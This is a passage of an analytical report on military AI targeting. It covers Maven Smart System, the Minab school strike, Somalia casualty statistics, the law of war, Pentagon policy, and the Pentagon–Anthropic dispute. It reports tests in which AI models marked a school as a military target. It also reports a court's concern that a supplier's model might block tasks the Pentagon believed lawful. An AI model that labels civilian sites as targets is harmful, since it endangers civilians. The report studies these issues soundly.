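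Even the official death toll is a bit unclear. Airwars refers to a review released in the summer of 2025 that acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes. Its archive entry for al-Qaim cites a December 2024 report in which the military admitted two deaths without specifying whether they happened in Iraq or Syria.

### The school at Minab

The Minab school strike is the case with the most evidence and the most people blaming AI. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian figures range from 155 to more than 175, according to Foreign Policy In Focus.

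The Pentagon has published very little about the Iran school strike. Reuters reported within a week that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces were probably responsible. In July, Democratic senators gave the administration another week to release the full findings, but it didn't (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the attack.

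In October, sources told Bloomberg that the Pentagon planned to hold its report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said publicly that it was ongoing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carries the story, adds that a House bill would require the report within 30 days of completion. That deadline would start only once the Pentagon called the report complete. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that the causes had still not been named.

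Most of the detail therefore comes from anonymous officials, more than two dozen of whom spoke to Bloomberg. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises what they said. By 2017, satellite images showed the school walled off from the Revolutionary Guard base its site had once belonged to, with separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 some US analysts recorded the changes, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which went on listing the site as a Guard facility.

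It is unclear whether MSS could read the system holding the analysts' remarks. Central Command had connected 179 sources by 2024, but that system may not have been among them. If MSS could read it, the software might have shown staff the contradiction.

Staff looked at satellite images of the site, but The New York Times reported in June that the images were seven years old and didn't show the school. This doesn't quite fit the rest of the account, because a 2019 image should have shown the football pitch that was visible in 2018. Perhaps the images were older or too coarse, or perhaps staff looked at a school without recognising it. A recent image would have solved the problem of age, but it might not have helped someone who already expected to see a barracks.

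According to the officials, the administration's order for an overwhelming assault left little time to finalise targets, and cuts had reduced the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

### What did AI do at Minab?

Accounts of the software's role have changed since the spring. On 11 March the New York Times quoted officials who said the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and blamed "human error in wartime". Klare writes that a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg later reported that investigators considered over-reliance on AI a contributing cause. The most specific account is in the Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, in which officials say some Central Command staff expected MSS to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

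These accounts could all be true. Software might have compiled the day's target list from a database in which people had left a wrong entry. Other people might then have trusted the list because the software gave no warning.

Staff very probably used MSS for this strike. Foreign Policy In Focus states that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, though that figure shows little about what Maven did for any one target.

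None of these accounts suggests that a detector mistook the school for something else. OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, blames an "AI-enabled target recognition error", which goes beyond the evidence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

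If the officials are right, the software contributed because people believed it was making checks that it wasn't. That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may be a fair description of the product, but if so, someone should have made sure that the people approving targets knew about these limits. What their training covered isn't public. A source told Bloomberg that, after the attack, Palantir built tools to re-review the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human review may have missed.

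Former officials similarly said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people may simply have been unable to keep up. A system that displays a ten-year-old label with no warning about its age could also be performing as programmed, so their account doesn't rule out that the software contributed to the harm.

Whether the strike would have happened without MSS depends on what would have replaced it. Officers working from whiteboards and the same database would have found the same wrong entry. US forces also made terrible mistakes before Maven existed. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) cites the 2015 bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients. But officers working by hand might have finalised fewer targets for the first day. Someone could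 then have ordered a new image before the school was hit, or the school could have stayed on the list and been hit a week later. If MSS had already included the checking tools that Palantir built afterwards, it might have prevented the attack.

The old database entry in the Minab case was certainly a human failure, but officials claim that staff were relying on the software to find such failures. Some commentators still conclude that AI wasn't the problem. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, benvanroo calls Minab a failure of the human intelligence pipeline and compares the reaction to blaming a self-driving Tesla when a human driver runs a red light and hits it. This comparison leaves out the officials' claim, which makes the software more like a car whose driver wrongly believes that it brakes for red lights. Lawfare better describes the trouble as a deeply flawed process for selecting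 targets, whether or not AI is part of it.

### Did civilian harm rise with Maven in Somalia?

A single strike may have unusual causes, so it makes sense to look at many. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept compared US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's detectors reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, that month. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

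| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase corresponds to the higher number of strikes. At the earlier average of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike.

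The rise in harm per strike is also uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap that size would appear by chance roughly one time in four or five, even if the underlying risk hadn't changed. A few very deadly strikes can also change the average number of deaths considerably.

The bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and contractors came to play a larger role. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria,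 Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism that reviewed 884 air operations in four countries. The investigation also linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may approve strikes and how much harm they may accept.

Judging by later strike numbers, policy seems to matter more than software. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 US strikes in Somalia under Obama, 219 in Trump's first term, 51 under Biden and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. Maven grew and improved throughout Biden's term, so it can hardly explain why strikes fell by three-quarters from Trump's first term.

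The comparison also doesn't separate strikes in which staff used Maven from those in which they didn't. The special forces in Somalia soon disconnected the detectors, so the software may have been at Baledogle for part of the later period without affecting anyone's decisions. According to Manson's book, the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain, and sometimes below 10%. But those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country.

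Shabibi acknowledges much of this. The article names the rule changes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. Its headline, that civilian deaths rose when the US military implemented AI, is accurate about the timing, but many readers will think it means AI caused the rise.

The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Intercept (2020) reports that US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, has long disputed counts like those of Airwars. It also reports that in February 2020, just after the period the study covers, the command admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018. Internal documents showed that in the first half of 2019 alone, the command had tracked seven reports of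 attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

The gap partly reflects different standards. Airwars gathers reports of harm, while the command accepts a case only if the evidence makes its responsibility more likely than not. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* describes a recent case that did not meet that standard, but also notes that the command has previously admitted harm after first denying it. The command's early total is therefore probably too low. Even a correct total would not show whether Maven played any part in the deaths.

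### Does better identification protect civilians?

Supporters of these systems claim the opposite, that better identification means fewer civilian deaths. The idea is plausible. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report from the US research organisation CNA, examined thousands of incidents to find out how civilians were harmed. In one, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. Software that matched reports to places correctly could have prevented this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports a similar hope and the objection that technology can't replace professional judgement.

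The same three questions apply to this claim. When staff called off a strike, did they use the software, did its output lead them to call it off, and would they have noticed the civilians anyway? The Pentagon hasn't published a case in which Maven flagged civilians and a commander then cancelled the strike. Such cases may well exist but go unreported, since a cancelled strike leaves nothing for journalists to investigate. But supporters can't count them as evidence until somebody documents them.

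The word "identification" is also used both for detecting an object and for understanding who is there and why. Maven's detectors find vehicles and people, as one reportedly did at Barisha. Protecting civilians requires knowing who is in a vehicle and why it is there. If a system improves only at finding vehicles, commanders have more of them to judge and so more chances to judge wrongly.

Greater accuracy may not reduce total harm if it leads to more strikes. With 153 strikes in Somalia instead of 64, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total at 25. Better identification also does not protect civilians whose deaths a commander knowingly accepts when striking a real target.

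Deaths per strike in Somalia rose by about 32%, but Maven could still have protected some people. If the looser rules alone would have raised deaths per strike by 76%, and Maven cut the resulting figure by a quarter, the rise would still be 32% (1.76 × 0.75 = 1.32). Shabibi is right that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but the data would probably look much the same if it had.

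Comparing Maven with self-driving cars has a similar problem. Companies and governments record crashes per mile for cars with and without self-driving technology, so people can compare the two. The equivalent for Maven would be civilian deaths per strike with and without it, for similar targets and under the same rules, but the Pentagon publishes neither figure.

### Which records would settle these cases?

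US officials have given different reasons for not saying where they used AI. In the al-Rawi case, Central Command said it couldn't know. Shabibi writes that the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is classified, which suggests that somebody could count them. Theiceman's *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI* reports that Southern Command cited operational security when it declined to say whether Maven had helped it attack boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. Classified records can be released later, but investigators can't fully reconstruct how a target was chosen if nobody recorded it.

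For the four cases, the most useful records would be these.

| Case | Records |
|---|---|
| Barisha | Maven's log of the detection, the video the commander saw, and the second Pentagon review |
| Al-Rawi | What first nominated the target, what it was, and the last images before impact |
| Minab | The database entry's history, the dates of the images staff opened, and what MSS displayed |
| Somalia | A list of the strikes in which staff used Maven, with the rules in force for each |

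Such records would mostly show whether staff used the software and whether its output contributed. To find out what would have happened without it, investigators would need a comparison. For Minab, they could give the original file, mixed with files on real military sites, to experienced targeting officers who hadn't heard of the case, some with MSS and some without. If both groups approved the school as a target equally often, the old record probably caused the error. If only the officers with MSS approved it, that would be strong evidence that the way staff used the software was at fault.

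Researchers could compare strikes in Somalia with and without Maven in the same months, so that the same rules applied to both. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that staff may have used Maven mainly for the hardest targets. To test the claim that Maven protects civilians, researchers would also need a list of cancelled strikes and the reasons for cancelling them.

Some of this could be made public. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation of the El Buur strike, and U.S. Africa Command has since opened a new investigation after receiving information from civil society groups. The Minab report could be even more useful if its investigators examined what the software showed and when. The earlier assessments that Airwars reviewed did not examine this.

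## What do law and policy require of the person who approves a strike?

An officer who approves a strike has the same legal duties whether the evidence comes from a scout or from MSS. Governments broadly agree that people remain responsible for these decisions and can't pass that responsibility to a machine, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. But governments haven't settled how much of the checking an officer may leave to software.

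### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. MSS has labelled the truck under the trees a missile launcher, and the treaty's three central rules would apply to a commander deciding whether to hit it.

- **Distinction** (Articles 48, 51 and 52). The commander may attack only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A launcher qualifies. A tanker taking fuel to a farm doesn't, but an identical one supplying an armoured unit would, and a detector can't see the difference.
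- **Proportionality** (Articles 51 and 57). The commander must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The treaty sets no ratio, and the test depends on what the commander could expect beforehand rather than on the final death toll.
- **Precautions** (Article 57). Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The choice between a jet and rockets is therefore partly a legal one.

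The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is not a party. Israel is not a party either, but Ukraine is, as are almost all NATO members other than the US. The US still accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding customary law, so its obligations differ from the Protocol's mostly in the details. For example, Articles 50 and 52 require an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person, or a normally civilian building such as a school, is civilian. The Pentagon long denied that customary law included such a presumption, and added a similar one to its law-of-war manual only in 2023.

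The presumption probably wouldn't have protected the school at Minab. It applies only if someone is in doubt, and the targeting staff apparently weren't, because their database listed the site as a military facility.

### What does "everything feasible" mean?

Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. Because the duty covers what an officer does to check a target as well as whether the officer is right, approving a strike without checking may break the law even if the target was a military one. A commander who checked carefully but was wrong hasn't necessarily broken it.

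Better software can make this duty more demanding. Getting a second image of the valley might once have taken a phone call and an hour's wait. If the approver can now open that image in two clicks, it is hard to argue that checking it wasn't feasible. The same is true of checking the date on an old database entry, if the system stores it.

It is less clear when the software's own output counts as verification. In the earlier example of a region with few launchers, a detector's label was right only 18% of the time on its own, but 91% of the time when an independent radar detector agreed. The law doesn't specify how accurate a label must be. But an officer who doesn't know which of these figures applies can't judge how much more checking is needed.

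A second AI model could check a target quickly, but perhaps not well. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes tests by Vals, a startup that evaluates AI models. Vals gave several models public satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, which showed a wall between the school and the base, and asked them to identify military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials when told the images were real, more often than any other model tested. Anthropic acknowledged that the results were unacceptable. They suggest that giving a model recent images wouldn't have been enough to protect the school. However, the request implied that there were targets to find, and the article gives no comparison with human analysts. The test also doesn't show that any of these models contributed to the real strike.

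Time is probably the hardest part of the question. If a launcher may fire within ten minutes, a short check could be all that is practicable. Lack of time doesn't excuse a short check of a building that has been on a target list for years.

The difficult case is an officer who has 45 seconds per target because headquarters wants 80 decisions an hour. Article 57 also covers the people who plan attacks, so it is probably best read as requiring them to allow enough time for checking. The officer could argue that he or she did everything feasible in 45 seconds, but headquarters chose that pace. If hurrying counted as an excuse, an armed force could reduce its legal duty by setting a faster pace. No court seems to have decided the point for software-assisted targeting.

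### Does decision support help or hinder compliance?

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems put lawful targeting at risk even though a person makes the final decision. Because makers and users present them as simple aids, the systems have largely escaped the attention that regulators give to autonomous weapons. Their speed and scale leave less room for human judgement, their outputs contain errors, and cognitive biases make people more likely to accept those errors. Dorsey and Bo are concerned that these problems, which might be manageable individually, can together lead to violations, particularly of the duty to take precautions.

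Supporters reply that careful use should improve compliance. Software can search more evidence than a tired analyst, and Blanchard and Bruun note suggestions that it could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure. If MSS shows a clinic beside the road, the commander can choose a smaller weapon or wait. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* presents this argument but finds it hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza, where faster targeting may have encouraged people to rely on unverified output.

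An article in *JUSTICE No. 76*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, defends Israel's procedures by arguing that the Israeli military uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stages, and that legal advisers later verify both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. This review would be a real safeguard if the advisers return to the original evidence and recheck the target's identity.

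The two sides disagree more about what happens in headquarters than about the law. There is still no public evidence on whether staff there use the saved time for checking.

The officer's task also depends on the type of software. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) distinguishes systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets. An officer using a tool that sorts images still has to identify a truck in the images, whereas an officer given a nomination has to accept or reject a proposed target.

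### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and, as far as is known, last changed in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate", because the Pentagon thinks the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A person doesn't have to approve each shot, and could exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on. An official quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023 also said the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system.

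MSS probably falls outside the directive, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, because MSS is a software platform with no weapon of its own. Even a weapon with a built-in detector that points out and ranks targets counts only as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target, so it generally does not need the senior review required for autonomous weapons. The argument for covering MSS is stronger when the software sends targets straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, as Palantir has described.

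Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy limit them to semi-autonomous use. A change in orders could therefore remove the human decision without any change to the weapon.

In a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, worried that a rapid revision could compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is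 Up For Debate* reports that the update was due by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that date, and the new text doesn't appear to be public.

The new joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 has received less notice but may matter more for MSS. It sets out the official procedures for deciding what US forces attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report on the unreleased document, says the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop". A chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that US forces may need completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without providing them, and expands the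 guidance on reducing civilian harm.

The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise anyone to remove the human decision today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official didn't specify whether accepting a detector's label counts as a critical decision, so the statement may not cover it.

### What has Congress done?

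Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on its policy. A December 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days about changes to Directive 3000.09, and the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act requires notice when the Pentagon waives the directive's review. Neither law appears to set a minimum standard for how a person must check a target that software recommends.

The proposed AI Guardrails Act would go further by putting limits on autonomous killing into law. There is no sign that Congress has passed it. The fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, an obvious place to include such limits, was also still stalled after the November elections. Even if the Guardrails Act passed, a ban on killing without human authorisation would have little effect on MSS, because a person already authorises each strike.

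### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a supplier may set its own limits on lawful military uses. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

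That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

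The Pentagon argued that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should have a veto over lawful operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, later made a more practical version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he pointed to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over the lawful uses of software the military depends on.

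Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law wasn't written with AI's capabilities in mind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The two restrictions apparently didn't affect how officers used Claude in MSS. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, and a strike that a person approves isn't autonomous in the usual sense. The disagreement was about what the Pentagon might want to do later.

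On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

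| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon |

The California judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process before acting. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The judge also noted that just before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company afterwards. Anthropic lost a claim about the separation of powers and some claims against individual agencies.

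The Washington majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

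The two rulings reached opposite outcomes but don't formally conflict, because they concern different laws. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two restrictions were wise. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could have bought another company's model instead.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided yet. For now, the Pentagon can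 keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the September ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

An "any lawful use" clause leaves the law and Pentagon policies as the only limits on how officers use a model. The law doesn't set a minimum accuracy or review time, so the limits depend a good deal on policies the Pentagon is now rewriting.

### Would new international rules cover decision support?

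SIPRI's researchers and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both want people to keep real control over targeting decisions and worry that officers will approve strikes passively. They differ more on what should happen next.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that this includes decision-support systems that are built into weapon platforms or influence how forces use weapons. MSS seems to qualify on the second ground. The US is not a party to the protocol, so Article 36 doesn't bind it, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

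Blanchard and Bruun treat the scope of Article 36 as unsettled and concentrate on where governments should discuss decision support. Governments could add it to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a dedicated process, or rely on broader discussions of military AI. They think the evidence could justify any of these options, but recommend that governments consider a dedicated process. Using the existing talks would save time, but those talks deal with a much narrower set of systems.

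In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft them and that governments haven't decided whether they will be binding. The rules probably won't cover MSS if it is used as US officials describe, with a person approving each strike, because the earlier Geneva talks dealt with systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention.

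The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons could still move. Blanchard and Bruun cite the Patriot missile system, which needs a human to fire it in one mode and fires by itself in another. They also warn that a decision-support system can become an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator only nominally reviews the output. There is no text yet, but if the drafters require a person to exercise real judgement, and not just to press a button, the rules could cover some uses of decision support.

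### Who answers for an error?

Suppose the detector labels a fuel tanker as a launcher, an analyst accepts the label, a commander approves the strike and a family dies.

**The state** has the clearest responsibility. Under international law, it is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual committed a crime. But compensation is hard to get, because foreign victims of US strikes can rarely sue successfully and condolence payments are usually voluntary.

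**The commander** is much harder to hold criminally responsible. Attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker does it wilfully, which many lawyers take to include recklessness but not an honest mistake. After US forces bombed the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that they hadn't known they were attacking a hospital. Reliance on software could make it easier to plead an honest mistake, since the commander can point to a label that others had accepted.

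That defence should weaken if the commander knew the label was often wrong. A commander who had seen figures showing that reviewers missed half the errors, and still demanded a faster pace, would be closer to recklessness. Awkwardly, this means a commander may be easier to defend in court if the headquarters never measures its errors.

The analyst is responsible for working with reasonable care. If the tanker was plainly visible and the analyst never opened the image, discipline might be fair. It would be less fair if headquarters allowed only 20 seconds per target or the software hid the original image. Blanchard and Bruun call a related difficulty the "many hands problem", in which a system's behaviour reflects decisions by many people, from its designers to its users. Each may have done something slightly wrong, but no one may have done enough to be individually liable.

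**The supplier** faces the least legal exposure in the United States. Under a defence that the Supreme Court recognised in 1988, a military contractor generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. It is unclear how courts would apply this to targeting software that changes every few weeks. The warning condition could matter a great deal in a case like Minab, where staff reportedly expected MSS to flag old intelligence. A court might ask whether Palantir had told the Pentagon that the software didn't make that check.

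## Why do operators say these systems must be used repeatedly in the field?

The people who built and first used Maven mostly don't claim that it worked well when it arrived. They say it became useful because units kept using it while developers kept fixing it, and that laboratory work couldn't have replaced this. Their argument has five premises:

1. The data that developers train on differ from what the system meets in use.
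2. Faults in networks and data links appear only when units connect.
3. Users discover what they need by using the tool.
4. Soldiers learn when to trust the tool by working with it.
5. Opponents change their behaviour, so a model that nobody updates becomes less accurate.

If these are all true, an armed force cannot get a finished system without first using it in the field. But field use includes exercises as well as combat, and people can easily treat evidence that a system needs exercises as a reason to use it in combat.

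### How good are the premises?

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first head, said in 2017 that when a detector reaches a real location, "it's flying against a different environment than it was trained on". His examples in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) were extra scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. He wanted developers to adjust the model in the first five days of any deployment. Distribution shift of this kind is well documented, so this is probably the best-supported premise for repeated field use. But the adjustment requires video from the new place, which developers can collect and use to correct the model before anyone acts on its detections.

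In the U.S. Army's *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven*, Lieutenant Colonel Robert Wells, who commands a helicopter unit, gives an example of a faulty connection between systems. During a 2024 exercise, his unit found that its flight-planning software didn't communicate with the map in MSS. Over several months, soldiers and Palantir engineers developed a workaround in which the unit publishes its routes through an airspace system that MSS already reads.

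Somebody could have found this fault by connecting the two programs in an office, so "only" in the second premise is too strong. Knowing which programs to connect is harder. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that full command and control requires linking hundreds of critical systems. Two hundred systems make 19,900 possible pairs, and an exercise quickly shows which pairs a staff relies on.

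Emelia Probasco said in Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption* that the Pentagon can't see what is possible until it makes experiments easier for companies to join. MSS, for example, changed direction to meet users' needs. The Army first gave its part of Maven to an intelligence brigade, but Maven's director, Drew Cukor, then found officers in the 18th Airborne Corps who wanted to connect intelligence with artillery. The change annoyed the intelligence staff, who had other plans for the money. A contract with a fixed list of requirements would have made the change much harder.

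The evidence on trust is more mixed. One soldier said early on of AI for artillery, "This s--- don't work". Probasco writes that such doubts faded with experience and later became a justified scepticism, in which operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. But the artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" had also started as a sceptic and gained experience. People learn when to trust a system only if they find out when it was wrong, which is easier in an exercise because the organisers know where the tanks are.

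The premise about opponents is the one that most clearly requires use in war. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, note that battlefield data lose value as a conflict changes. Many Ukrainian drone missions fail because Russian forces interfere with the radio link to the pilot. Developers are therefore training models that can follow a target without a pilot, and Russian crews will presumably try to confuse them. In an exercise, organisers can disguise their own trucks, but only in ways they have thought of themselves.

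### What has repeated use improved?

These are the main published results, with the setting each one came from.

| When | Reported result | What improved | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Correct labels up from about 60% to 80% | Accuracy | Live operations |
| 2020 to 2024 | Time to pass a target down from 743 minutes to under one | Speed | Exercises |
| By 2024 | About 20 staff match a 2003 cell of over 2,000 | Staffing | Exercises, compared with a war |
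| Probably 2022 | 62 software updates in ten months | Pace of software changes | Live operations |
| By April 2025 | Ten times as many targets a day at Central Command | Capacity | An experiment, then the command's own use |
| April 2025 | New data links in the Pacific | Connection | An exercise, then live operations |
| December 2025 | Launchers, helicopters and radars share data | Connection | Exercise |

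Accuracy appears only in the oldest result, and none of the results comes clearly from combat by US forces.

### Six corrections in about eight days

In December 2017, special operations analysts tried Maven's detection software on video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. A few days into the trial, it correctly labelled people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time, according to Government Executive. Maven's team of 12 refined the model six times in about eight days, and the figure rose to around 80%. Analysts corrected the model's wrong labels, which gave it more examples to learn from.

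If the figures are right, the share of wrong labels halved in about a week. The labels were for live battlefield video, but the article doesn't mention any strikes that relied on them.

Kraus, drawing on Katrina Manson's book, gives a much less flattering account in which operators disconnected the software and more than half of its detections were still wrong after later adjustments. The two accounts could describe different deployments, since Government Executive reports a trial in the Middle East and Manson places the first deployment in Somalia. The figures may also measure different things, since the 80% could be recall rather than precision.

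Shanahan's team was also reporting on its own work, after tuning the model to one location. By his argument, the model would need correcting again at the next location. The rise to 80% shows that quick local corrections can work, but not that Maven as a whole was 80% accurate.

### The Scarlet Dragon cycle

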